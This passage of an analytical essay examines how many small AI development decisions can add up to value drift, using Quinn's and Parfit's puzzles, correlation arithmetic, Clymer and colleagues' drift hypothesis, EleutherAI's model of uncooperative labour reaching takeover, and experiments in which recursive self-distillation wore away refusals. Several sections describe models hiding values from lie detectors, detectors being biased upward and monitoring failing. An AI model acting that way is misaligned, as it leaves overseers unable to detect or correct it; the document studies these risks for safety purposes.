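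Quinn advises the man to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this advice doesn't cover a man who never makes a plan. If he goes all the way to 1,000, he has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge his choices by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted it.

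Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong earlier. Tenenbaum and Raffman summarize their argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since the two ends of the dial feel different, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. That is evidence of a real difference in pain, and at some point one more increase will no longer be worth the money.

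Tenenbaum and Raffman find this unconvincing, partly because of what it implies about a single offer. Someone already in pain who was offered a large sum for one undetectable increase, with no further offers to follow, could surely accept, even if that increase was the one at which the self-torturer should stop. They compare avoiding terrible pain to writing a good book. Both are "vague projects", which require many actions over time but no particular one. You can fail to write the book even though you didn't have to write on any particular afternoon. Similarly, the self-torturer's pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is.

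Other philosophers doubt that the project is vague. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is only a matter of degree, so every increase in pain is a little worse. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the puzzle is an instance of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, he argues, the puzzle gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that every advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that in some cases he still ought not to advance.

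The dispute affects whether a better rule for approving individual decisions could solve the problem. If values are graded, as Arntzenius and McCarthy's answer suggests, then a series with a bad total must contain some decisions that did more harm than good. A rule that counted each decision's exact effect, instead of treating small effects as zero, would stop them, but it would be extremely expensive to apply. Repeated descriptions average out noise, but training runs cost more than descriptions. If the standard deviation between seeds is half a point, detecting an effect of 0.02 points with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 training runs for each option. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, even perfect measurement of single decisions might not reveal any that should be rejected. On either view, "a clear gain and no noticeable difference" is a bad rule to apply 1,000 times.

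The puzzle is less like AI development in other respects. The self-torturer knows that the offers will continue and can compare his current setting with 0 every week, but he can never go back. A company that keeps its checkpoints usually can go back, but its agents may never compare the latest model with the first. An agent that sees one proposed change and none of the other 999 is more like the character Tenenbaum and Raffman call the amnesiac self-torturer, who faces the same choices, remembers none of the earlier ones and has no reason to expect more. He ends in the same agony, yet he seems to have chosen reasonably each time. In the agent's case, whoever arranged for it to see so little made the mistake.

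### Parfit's harmless torturers

Quinn's example has one man making all the choices, but the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) spreads them over many people in *Reasons and Persons*. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot perceive the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of the Harmless Torturers, as Parfit calls them, makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

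Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly. He finds it absurd to conclude otherwise, as anyone must who thinks that imperceptible effects can never make an act wrong. He offers two possible explanations. Pain may be able to worsen by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds slightly to the suffering of a thousand people, and those additions sum to a great deal of suffering. Or each torturer may act wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering.

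To separate these explanations, Parfit imagines that only one torturer comes to work. Natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as 500 turns would have produced. The torturer presses his button with the same effect as on any other day, but he belongs to no group. Parfit was inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly. Many people disagreed, so Parfit thought it safer to rely on what groups do together.

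In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdraws his earlier appeal to groups and argues that the effects of single acts can explain every case. Thinking about the group may still help people see the harm they do. But dividing the group's total effect equally among its members gives the wrong answer whenever an extra act does more or less than the average. For example, adding a pint to a water cart for thirsty men helps them only if the cart isn't already full. Dietz, in *What We Together Ought to Do*, defends the idea that a group as such can have reasons, but he too argues that a group's reasons to do good never change what an individual ought to do.

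Parfit's distinction between marginal and average effects matters for development decisions. Suppose five tests overlap and agents remove them one by one. The first four removals may have almost no effect, while the fifth leaves the company unable to detect the problems the tests used to catch. Dividing the total loss equally among the five removals would badly understate the effect of the last one.

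The comparison with the Bad Old Days also suggests that audits of individual agents could miss cumulative drift. If one agent made 1,000 choices that each slightly weakened refusals, someone reading its record might notice the pattern. Dividing those choices among 1,000 agents would produce the same successor, but each record would look clean because it would contain only one of them.

Parfit's moral verdict applies less well here. His group explanation assumes that each torturer knows what the others are doing, but an agent that edits a rubric may not know that others are loosening filters. So although his cases show that effects too small to notice can matter in total, they don't show that anyone in the company has acted badly.

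### Why this is not a slippery slope

Some versions of this argument can fairly be called slippery-slope arguments, in which a harmless first step supposedly leads to disaster. The weaker claim is that passing the three tests *does not guarantee* a safe series. One counterexample is enough to show this, and the dropped test followed by the new rubric provides it. The claim that real series *will* move a successor's values a long way is stronger. It needs a mechanism that makes the effects add up, because shifts in unrelated directions largely cancel.

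Quinn and Parfit stipulate that the small effects all go in the same direction. Quinn's dial only goes up, and each of Parfit's switches increases the pain. Kagan (2011) describes the general form of such cases, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, although it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. This description doesn't explain why enough people would act that way. Parfit's fishermen have a reason to. Each catches more if he doesn't restrict his catch, and every other fisherman loses very little as a result. Because they all respond to the same incentive, the small losses add up, and within a few seasons they can't feed their families.

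Incentives in AI development could play the same role. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that evaluation rewards capability over safety whenever the score leaves safety out, and cites a finding that safety training measurably reduces reasoning performance. If cautious checkpoints tend to score slightly lower on programming, an agent that always continues from the highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to pick less cautious ones. The paper calls this pressure an intrinsic property of optimization, but that is an overstatement, because the pressure is absent when caution and the score are unrelated or when the score includes safety. A company can check whether the pressure exists in its own development by comparing caution and scores across its past checkpoints.

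A shared habit could have the same effect. If one model makes most of the decisions and slightly prefers direct answers, that preference may show up in the data filter, the rubric and the choice of examples, even though it makes each decision without reference to the others.

A series of decisions can also go wrong without a common direction. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the hypothesis that each cigarette does a little lasting damage with the hypothesis that each carries a small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. Similarly, if each of 1,000 decisions had an independent one in 1,000 chance of seriously damaging the successor's values, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 percent. The damage would come from a single bad decision rather than cumulative drift, but a rule that permits decisions with small risks would still have allowed it.

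A company can test whether the decisions in a particular process push in a common direction, and it doesn't have to measure every decision to do so. It could train one successor with fifty of the agents' decisions and another without them. If each decision lowers the refusal rate by 0.02 points, the fifty together lower it by one point, which a handful of training runs with the decisions and a handful without should reveal. If the effects cancel, the two successors will refuse about equally often.

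## When small effects cancel and when they add up

The combined effect of 1,000 small changes on a successor depends less on their size than on how much they have in common. Suppose each decision in the invented cycle shifts the share of dangerous requests that the successor refuses by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. About two-thirds of the decisions would then shift the share by less than 0.1 points. Chance differences between training runs are about five times as large, so nobody would notice any single shift.

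### The arithmetic

For n effects, each with standard deviation s, and a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of the total is

n · s² · (1 + (n − 1) · r).

The square root of the variance is the total's standard deviation, or spread. A correlation of 0 means that the size of one effect doesn't help predict the size of another, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together.

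If the effects are independent, r is 0 and the spread after 1,000 decisions is √1,000 × 0.1, or about 3.2 points, because most of the shifts cancel. If the totals follow a bell curve, the refusal rate has about an 11 percent chance of ending more than five points from where it started.

With a correlation of 0.01, the spread is about 10.5 points and the chance of a shift of more than five points is about 63 percent. Comparing a few decisions could not reveal a correlation this weak, but every pair in the series adds a little to the variance.

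A shared bias matters even more. With the earlier example's average fall of 0.02 points per decision, the expected total fall after 1,000 decisions is 20 points. Independent variation adds a spread of 3.2 points, so about 95 percent of such series would end with a fall of between 14 and 26 points. The total from a bias grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while independent variation grows only with the square root of that number. In this example, the two are equal after 25 decisions, at half a point each, and after 1,000 the bias is more than six times as large.

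A company therefore needs a large batch of decisions to test whether they share a common direction. In a batch of 50, the bias causes a one-point fall, but chance differences among the decisions have a spread of 0.7 points, which could hide or exaggerate it. In a batch of 200, the bias causes a four-point fall and the spread is 1.4 points.

A correlation of 0.01 would result if the decisions in each series shared a push, typically about 0.01 points per decision, that could be positive or negative. A company that runs the series once sees only one such push and can't tell it from a permanent bias.

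### What correction changes

These totals assume that nothing corrects the drift. Suppose instead that after each decision, further training removes 1 percent of the accumulated deviation from the starting model. This does almost nothing at first, but once the deviation reaches two points, each correction removes 0.02 points, which is as much as the next decision adds. The drop in refusals therefore levels off near two points instead of reaching 20. In general, the deviation settles at about the bias per decision divided by the fraction that correction removes. Correction also reduces the spread from independent variation, from 3.2 points to about 0.7.

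| Decisions | Spread, independent effects | Spread, correlation of 0.01 | Shift from a bias of 0.02 | Same bias with 1% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 20 | 2.0 |

Forecasts of steady decay depend heavily on whether some of the loss is recovered along the way. For example, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* forecasts a 40 percent loss of compliance by compounding a 1 percent loss per generation with no recovery. If each generation's safety training restored a tenth of the compliance lost so far, the loss would level off at about 8 percent.

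*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds the same balance into an economic model. Alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at T / (T + ηΔ), where T is the effort people put into verification, Δ is roughly how far AI systems' abilities outrun what people can verify, and η is how strongly that gap erodes alignment. If T equals ηΔ, alignment settles at one half. With no verification and a positive gap, alignment decays exponentially toward zero. These results follow from the equation, so they don't show that real oversight works this way.

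*Drift No More?* (2025) measured a simpler kind of drift by tracking how far models' replies diverged over long conversations. Brief reminders lowered the level at which the divergence settled. The larger the divergence at one turn, the more it tended to shrink at the next, with a correlation stronger than −0.7. However, random scatter around a fixed level would also produce a correlation of about −0.7, so the result is good evidence that the divergence stayed bounded but weaker evidence that anything pulled it back. The models' weights also stayed the same throughout, whereas they change during development.

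The two-point result assumes that each correction pulls the model toward a fixed baseline, the starting model. Correcting toward the most recently approved version would leave earlier drift in place. Correction also works only on behaviour that someone measures. If a fifth of the bias affects behaviour that no test covers, that part adds up to four points after 1,000 decisions and eight after 2,000, whatever happens to the rest.

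Drift may also weaken the correction, for instance if the successor grades the answers used to correct the next model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots from round to round. Suppose the 1 percent correction weakens steadily as the deviation grows and fails completely at ten points. With a bias of 0.02, the deviation then settles at about 2.8 points. But if an accident pushes it past 7.2 points, the correction is too weak to offset the bias and the deviation grows without limit. If the bias rises from 0.02 to just over 0.025, the deviation never settles, so a process that has looked stable for a long time could fail after a small change.

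### Why automated decisions may share a bias

In the hypothetical cycle, copies of one model may both make and review most of the decisions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' work to be more correlated than human work because the agents share weights, architecture and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its systematic biases. Human colleagues share assumptions too, but they differ in education, experience and temperament, whereas a thousand copies of one model are more like a single engineer making all 1,000 decisions.

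In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested how often copies of a model fail together. In a preregistered experiment of 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules, not a model, scored the results. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

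In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. A group of n agents whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) · r) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to only about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

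Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or architecture, and also between more accurate models from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If this trend continues, using another company's model as a reviewer will help less as models improve.

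Some of this similarity comes from the questions themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But an event nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, even if they reason differently. Hard exam questions with one tempting wrong answer have a similar effect.

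More importantly, all these studies measured wrong answers or failed tasks. None measured whether development decisions by the same model shift a successor's values in the same direction. A model could make the same arithmetic mistakes every time and still have no consistent effect on its successor's refusals. The studies therefore can't be used to estimate r in the formula. But since a correlation of 0.01 already triples the spread after 1,000 decisions, even a correlation much weaker than the ones they found would matter if it applied to values.

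Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer some evidence on the other side. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family repeatedly on the same tasks, which included science questions, programming and safety tests. They then divided the error into bias, which is consistent from run to run, and variance, which is not. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

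Inconsistent errors tend to cancel, so this is partly reassuring. But an agent that seems erratic in every individual choice can still move the successor steadily in one direction, because variance can make up most of the effect of each decision without making up most of the total. In the worked example, variance accounts for 96 percent of the expected squared effect of a single decision, and the bias of 0.02 points accounts for only 4 percent. After 1,000 decisions, the bias accounts for about 98 percent of the expected squared total.

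### How approval can create a bias

Approved decisions can be biased even if the agents proposing them are not. Suppose half of the agents' proposals raise refusals of dangerous requests by 0.1 points and half lower them by the same amount. Suppose also that reviewers reject 40 percent of the proposals that make the model more cautious, because these also cause needless refusals, which annoy users and show up in product tests. They reject only 10 percent of the proposals that make it less cautious, because the harm is rarer and harder to see. Of every 100 proposals, reviewers then approve 30 that raise refusals and 45 that lower them. The average approved decision therefore lowers refusals by 0.02 points, and 1,000 approved decisions lower them by 20 points.

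Every rejection in this example may be justified. The bias comes entirely from reviewers noticing more in one direction than in the other. More review of the same kind would worsen the bias by removing more of the proposals that offset the rest.

Training agents on human approval can make this problem worse because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. If reviewers rarely notice a loss of caution, training does little to teach an agent to preserve it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in AI development, and it depends on reviewers missing errors that reduce caution more often than errors that increase it. A company could test for this by planting both kinds of error and comparing how often reviewers catch each.

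The evidence that the successor is safe can have the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten assume the same theory of how a model's character forms. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability falls only to about 2.6 percent.

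This can happen even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Checking pairs of papers for common assumptions would help, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The links can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every result that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

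### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A shared bias needs a cause, such as a habit of the agents or a gap in review. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) considers whether repeated change would produce misalignment by itself. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. This would happen even if developers kept selecting for alignment, provided that their measures of alignment were fixed and unreliable.

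One illustration is an agent whose long-term memory gradually changes its attitudes. Developers first correct the changes they can see. When agents begin to keep new values to themselves, developers use lie detectors and retrain the agents until the detectors stop firing. Retraining realigns the agents that are caught, but they later drift again. Agents that evade detection stay misaligned, so misalignment that no detector can find becomes more common over time.

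The first argument for the hypothesis is an analogy between alignment and a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in a pot is a specific arrangement, and random molecular motion spreads it out. An aligned model is also in a specific state, so random changes to its weights or memory should tend to move it out of that state. A burner can keep the pot warm until its fuel runs out, and selection for alignment may also run out. When developers train a language model against a fixed reward model, it eventually learns to score well without answering well, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family", so researchers limit the number of training steps. A fixed measure of alignment may likewise become less useful the longer developers use it for selection.

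Clymer and colleagues raise a strong objection to their own argument. Developers will correct any misalignment they can see, so a model has to drift into misalignment that stays hidden. But hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific state, so if being specific makes alignment unstable, it should make hidden misalignment unstable too. Their hypothesis therefore holds only if something makes models move from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse.

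According to the *counting argument*, there may be far more ways for a model to be misaligned and appear aligned than to be aligned. For this to cause drift, three things must be true. Hidden misalignment must occupy a much larger region of the space of possible weights than alignment does. Training must be able to move a model from one region to the other without passing through weights that perform noticeably worse. And long training must tend to carry models into larger regions wherever they start. As far as Clymer and colleagues knew, nobody had tested any of these claims.

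Their observations gave the hypothesis little support. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers hadn't trained to be harmless or honest, should have been especially prone to coherent misalignment, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most misbehaviour they had seen resembled characters from the pretraining text or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals a model had acquired by chance. Their small fine-tuning test was inconclusive. A reader replied to the post that if random changes damage fine-tuning, the model will most likely go back to behaving like the pretrained model, which might be incoherent but would probably not have misaligned goals.

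### Two toy models of drift

Clymer and colleagues also built two simple models to see how quickly drift might happen. The first simulates 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step and is either detectable or undetectable. At every step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose traits are drawn from the remaining population.

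Drift in this model is surprisingly slow. The aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it falls about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 100 and 200. This happens because agents that drift quickly become misaligned first. Most agents still aligned after 10 steps take longer than 10 steps to drift, and most still aligned after 20 take longer than 20. But the aligned share never recovers, because nothing removes misaligned agents that developers can't detect. When few agents were stable at the start, much more hidden misalignment built up before drift slowed.

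The second model represents training by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers a little at a time to improve a score. It has four adjustable numbers: the model's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures alignment. The score rewards capability and the detector's reading, and occasionally adds a tiny penalty for alignment to represent stray pushes in the wrong direction. The detector's reading is

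min(1, (alignment + detector bias) × random noise).

Training can raise the detector's alignment reading by making the model more aligned or by making the detector overestimate alignment, and it does both. As this overestimate grows, alignment can fall a long way without lowering the reading, so a model that is half misaligned may still appear perfectly aligned.

Clymer and colleagues separated two causes. When they removed the penalty, noise alone raised the detector's bias. A noisy detector sometimes marks down an aligned model, and training reduces these markdowns by biasing the detector upward. When they removed the noise and restored the penalty, alignment still drifted downward. Each time the detector caught some misalignment, training corrected part of it but also made the detector slightly less sensitive to later misalignment. They compare this to hammering a nail into the side of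 a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box further away.

They then made detector bias reduce the model's performance. For example, fooling a lie detector might require distorting internal representations that the model also needs for programming. When the reduction was large enough, the model stayed aligned. Whether such a reduction occurs in real models is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between detectors.

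In development, a rubric, a set of tests or a reviewer may serve as the detector. The second toy model applies most directly when training uses the detector's reading as part of the score. If developers only look at the reading afterwards, training cannot directly inflate it, but repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best reading would still favour models that happen to get inflated readings.

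Drift could also be real but too slow to matter, if developers find better measures faster than misaligned models learn to evade the old ones. Clymer and colleagues expect this to become harder as models get better at hiding their aims and go through more training. But people often keep roughly the same values for decades, and AI labour can help prevent drift as well as cause it. Overall, Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either false or harmless, though they consider it a real possibility.

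That verdict applies to hidden, catastrophic misalignment, but cumulative drift requires much less, only a change that nobody is measuring. A model's refusals of dangerous requests can fall by 20 points without the model concealing anything or having a goal of its own. The objection that hidden misalignment is a very specific state is weak against this kind of change, because a model can differ slightly from its specification in many ways that a given set of tests doesn't cover.

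### EleutherAI's model of two labour pools

A more ambitious 2026 model from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. David Johnston was its main author. Labour is *uncooperative* if it involves behaviour that a later audit with better methods would flag and that tends to reproduce itself in successors. The rest is cooperative. The division applies to tasks, so a single AI model can contribute to both pools.

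Four processes change the size of the uncooperative pool. Cooperative and human developers accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which the model calls leakage. Uncooperative labour reproduces itself. Monitoring detects some of the misbehaviour, and repair then removes part of what monitoring has found. The central equation is

q′ = γ · (Fᵤ / F − q).

Here q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, Fᵤ is new uncooperative labour, F is all new labour, and γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. If the uncooperative pool's share of new labour is larger than its present share of all AI labour, its share grows. New uncooperative labour is

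Fᵤ = (1 − R) · (ℓ · (1 − q + h) + k · q),

where ℓ is the leakage rate, h is human labour relative to AI labour, k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and R is the fraction that repairs intercept. This version uses one leakage rate for people and AI systems, as EleutherAI's central estimate does.

The repaired fraction is R = s / (b + s + e), where b is the accumulated stock of known problems awaiting repair, s is the stock of repaired problems, and e is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. Cooperative AI and people add to the known problems, which move from b to s at a rate ρ. Uncooperative AI adds to e by developing ways to evade monitoring, but e also grows without any deceit, because larger and more complex systems are harder to inspect. As AI labour grows, all three stocks shrink relative to it.

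The model measures time by growth in AI labour instead of years, so faster AI development brings the same outcome sooner. EleutherAI estimates that AI labour contributes a fifth as much as human labour today. It takes 2.5 percent as the observed share of misbehaviour, based on rates of deception and sabotage that AI companies report. It assumes that monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour, which puts the true share at 5 percent. Leakage of 6.2 percent would then keep the share at its present level. The central estimate for k is 1, meaning neither pool has an advantage in reproducing itself.

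With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The share passes 10 percent when AI labour is about ten times human labour. If recent growth continues, that happens roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal, and the share passes 20 percent more than five years after they are equal.

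The 25 percent figure can be checked for the stage when human labour has become negligible. Suppose there are 100 units of AI labour, of which 25 are uncooperative. Those 25 reproduce themselves, and leakage adds 6.2 percent of the other 75, or about 4.7 units, which brings the uncooperative total to 29.7. Repairs intercept about 19 percent of this, leaving 24.1 units. Of the intercepted labour, 70 percent is destroyed, as when a filter blocks an output, so total new labour is about 96 units. The uncooperative share is again 25 percent.

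The uncooperative share is lower today because people still do most of the work, and uncooperative AI labour is too small a part of the total for its self-reproduction to matter much. As human labour becomes relatively less important, self-reproduction adds to leakage and the uncooperative share rises, even though neither rate has changed. Without self-reproduction, the share would level off near 5 percent. In this model, then, accidental errors by well-behaved developers push the share past the 10 percent threshold only if the systems they produce pass the problem on.

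### What would reverse the result

EleutherAI looked for single changes that would keep the share below 10 percent in the long run.

| Change | Central estimate | Needed to stay below 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 6.2 percent | Below about 3 percent |
| Self-reproduction of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative | 1 | Below about 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort or effectiveness | Present level | About three times as much |
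| Rate of repair | Present level | About six times as fast |

The benefit of faster repair soon levels off, because developers can repair only what monitoring has found. Even extremely fast repair can't bring the share below about 8 percent. Changing only the starting share, the leakage from human work or people's skill at monitoring doesn't help in the long run, because the share converges to the same level.

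Small changes in the other direction can be disastrous. In the companion article *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston reports that raising self-reproduction by only 3 to 4 percent leads to a full takeover by uncooperative labour. This happens because a growing uncooperative pool makes monitoring less effective, as in the earlier example of weakening correction. When EleutherAI sampled values across the ranges it thought plausible, 35 percent of the simulated futures stayed below the 10 percent line.

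The rate of misbehaviour detected by monitoring would help to distinguish safe futures from unsafe ones, but not reliably. The chance of a safe outcome rose from 35 to 60 percent if the detected rate was at or below today's level when AI and human labour became equal, and fell to 29 percent if it was higher. But for every safe path, EleutherAI found an unsafe one whose detected rate stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's rate indefinitely.

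### How far to trust the 25 percent figure

Johnston puts little weight on the results as predictions, mainly because the model treats all current misbehaviour as self-reproducing. He believes almost none of it is today, and the assumption is a crude way to allow for a future in which more of it will be. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent. The headline result therefore depends mostly on an assumption about the future that present data can't confirm.

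Other values in the model also have weak support. EleutherAI bases its estimate that monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour on artificial monitoring tests and figures from cybersecurity. It assumes that leakage stays constant as AI models improve, although it also gives reasons to expect a rise. Its two pools group mildly careless work with deliberate subversion. It also assumes that repairs are never applied to cooperative work by mistake, and that developers never respond to bad news by spending more on safety. Such spending would probably make the real outcome better than the one EleutherAI models.

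Some omissions make the model too optimistic. For example, when EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate, the proportion of safe futures fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. A brief period in which misbehaviour spreads easily can do lasting damage that a brief quiet period does little to offset.

EleutherAI found support for one of the model's predictions, that newer audits will uncover more misbehaviour in the same older AI model. Scores for the same AI model tend to rise across successive Anthropic model cards. But the newer audits also used different judge models, which may have been stricter. As a reader of Johnston's article objected, a rising count shows more true misbehaviour only if the rate of false alarms stays the same.

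Another worry is that deceptive AI would make any such forecast useless. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short guide to the model, argues in response that deception distorts the observed rate of misbehaviour much more easily than the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction. That may be true, but EleutherAI had to infer its leakage rate from the observed misbehaviour. Better estimates would need evidence of what models pass on to their successors. Johnston calls the poor state of that evidence the part of the model he is least satisfied with.

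## What experiments with repeated training have found

The evidence Johnston wanted about what models pass on to their successors is starting to appear. Several groups have repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs or its predecessor's, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, models that had refused most dangerous requests ended up complying with nearly all of them, although every comment they received looked harmless. In another, traits that researchers had planted mostly stayed the same or faded.

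### Refusals that wore away

The loss of refusals comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request together with some extra text, such as a user's comment. The student sees only the request. For a request x, extra text f and the answer so far y, training reduces the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token:

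π(next token | x, y) and π(next token | x, f, y).

The model π therefore learns to answer as if the extra text were there. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update, so the teacher and the student both keep changing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, on only 20 requests from a list of harmful requests. Both models initially refused these requests or answered them safely. The text added to requests was either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". Neither is an instruction to comply, and before training, adding either one did not make the models more compliant. The instruction "Do not help with my request" served as a control.

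The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the 20. When the teacher wrote the training answers, "Excellent" raised compliance from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4, and "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89 percent. When the student wrote the answers, the models reached 47 to 57 percent with "Excellent", and Qwen3 reached 73 percent with "I like Owls". The control instruction lowered compliance or left it about the same.

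Qwen3 reached 97 percent after only six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 small updates. Its scores on school mathematics and on following instructions held up, so an agent that chose checkpoints by those scores would have had no reason to reject this one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few words and that the loop then amplifies the shift. Earlier research suggests that safety training acts mainly on those first words, and the trained models differed most from the originals there. Suppose, for example, that the odds of opening with "Here is" instead of "I'm sorry" start at 1 to 100, and the extra text multiplies them by 1.1. Nobody would notice that change. But if the student learns the new odds, becomes the teacher and sees the extra text again, the odds grow by the same factor every round. After 50 rounds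 they are about 117 to 100, and the model opens with "Here is" more than half the time.

Two further runs fit this explanation. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the models on the original 20 safe answers, and it did not rise when they kept the original model as a permanent teacher. In the illustration, the odds would stay at 1.1 to 100 with a permanent teacher.

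A fixed phrase is artificial feedback, so the researchers also tried a user simulated by Qwen3 8B. The user was either enthusiastic or practical, and the researchers instructed it to accept refusals. When the user commented after each answer, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31 to as much as 55 percent. When the user stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear language, compliance reached 64 percent. The commenting user praised whatever it received, including unsafe answers once the model began to give them.

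The choice of requests also mattered. In preliminary trials, randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the effect, though the paper gives no numbers for them. With 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones, Qwen3's compliance rose to 72 percent when the teacher wrote the answers but fell to 14 percent when the student did. Harmless requests that the researchers had selected to cause the effect raised compliance to 83 percent. Innocuous data therefore does not guarantee a safe result, but because these requests were chosen deliberately, they provide little evidence of how often ordinary data would do the same.

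Within the Qwen3 family, the effect grew with model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the 32-billion-weight model rose by 64 points. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, which may strengthen the signal. They also refused more at the start, so their compliance had more room to rise.

The 97 percent figure is close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the point in each run when the model was most compliant. They excluded models if more than 5 percent of their answers had become nonsense, which happens if the loop runs long enough. They tested only two model families, and their explanation is still a hypothesis.

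Even so, this result resembles Quinn's puzzle more closely than any other experiment here. Someone who inspected the first updates would have seen a friendly comment and a model that refused dangerous requests. The harm appeared only over the series of updates, but it would have been easy to catch by comparing the original and finished models on SORRY-Bench.

### Planted traits that mostly faded

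Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They first trained models to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), misanthropy, superstitious optimism about luck, and a mystical, effusive style they call "bliss". Each model then produced the training text for the next, and a separate model scored every generation for the trait on a scale of 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if any score from the fourth cycle onward was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

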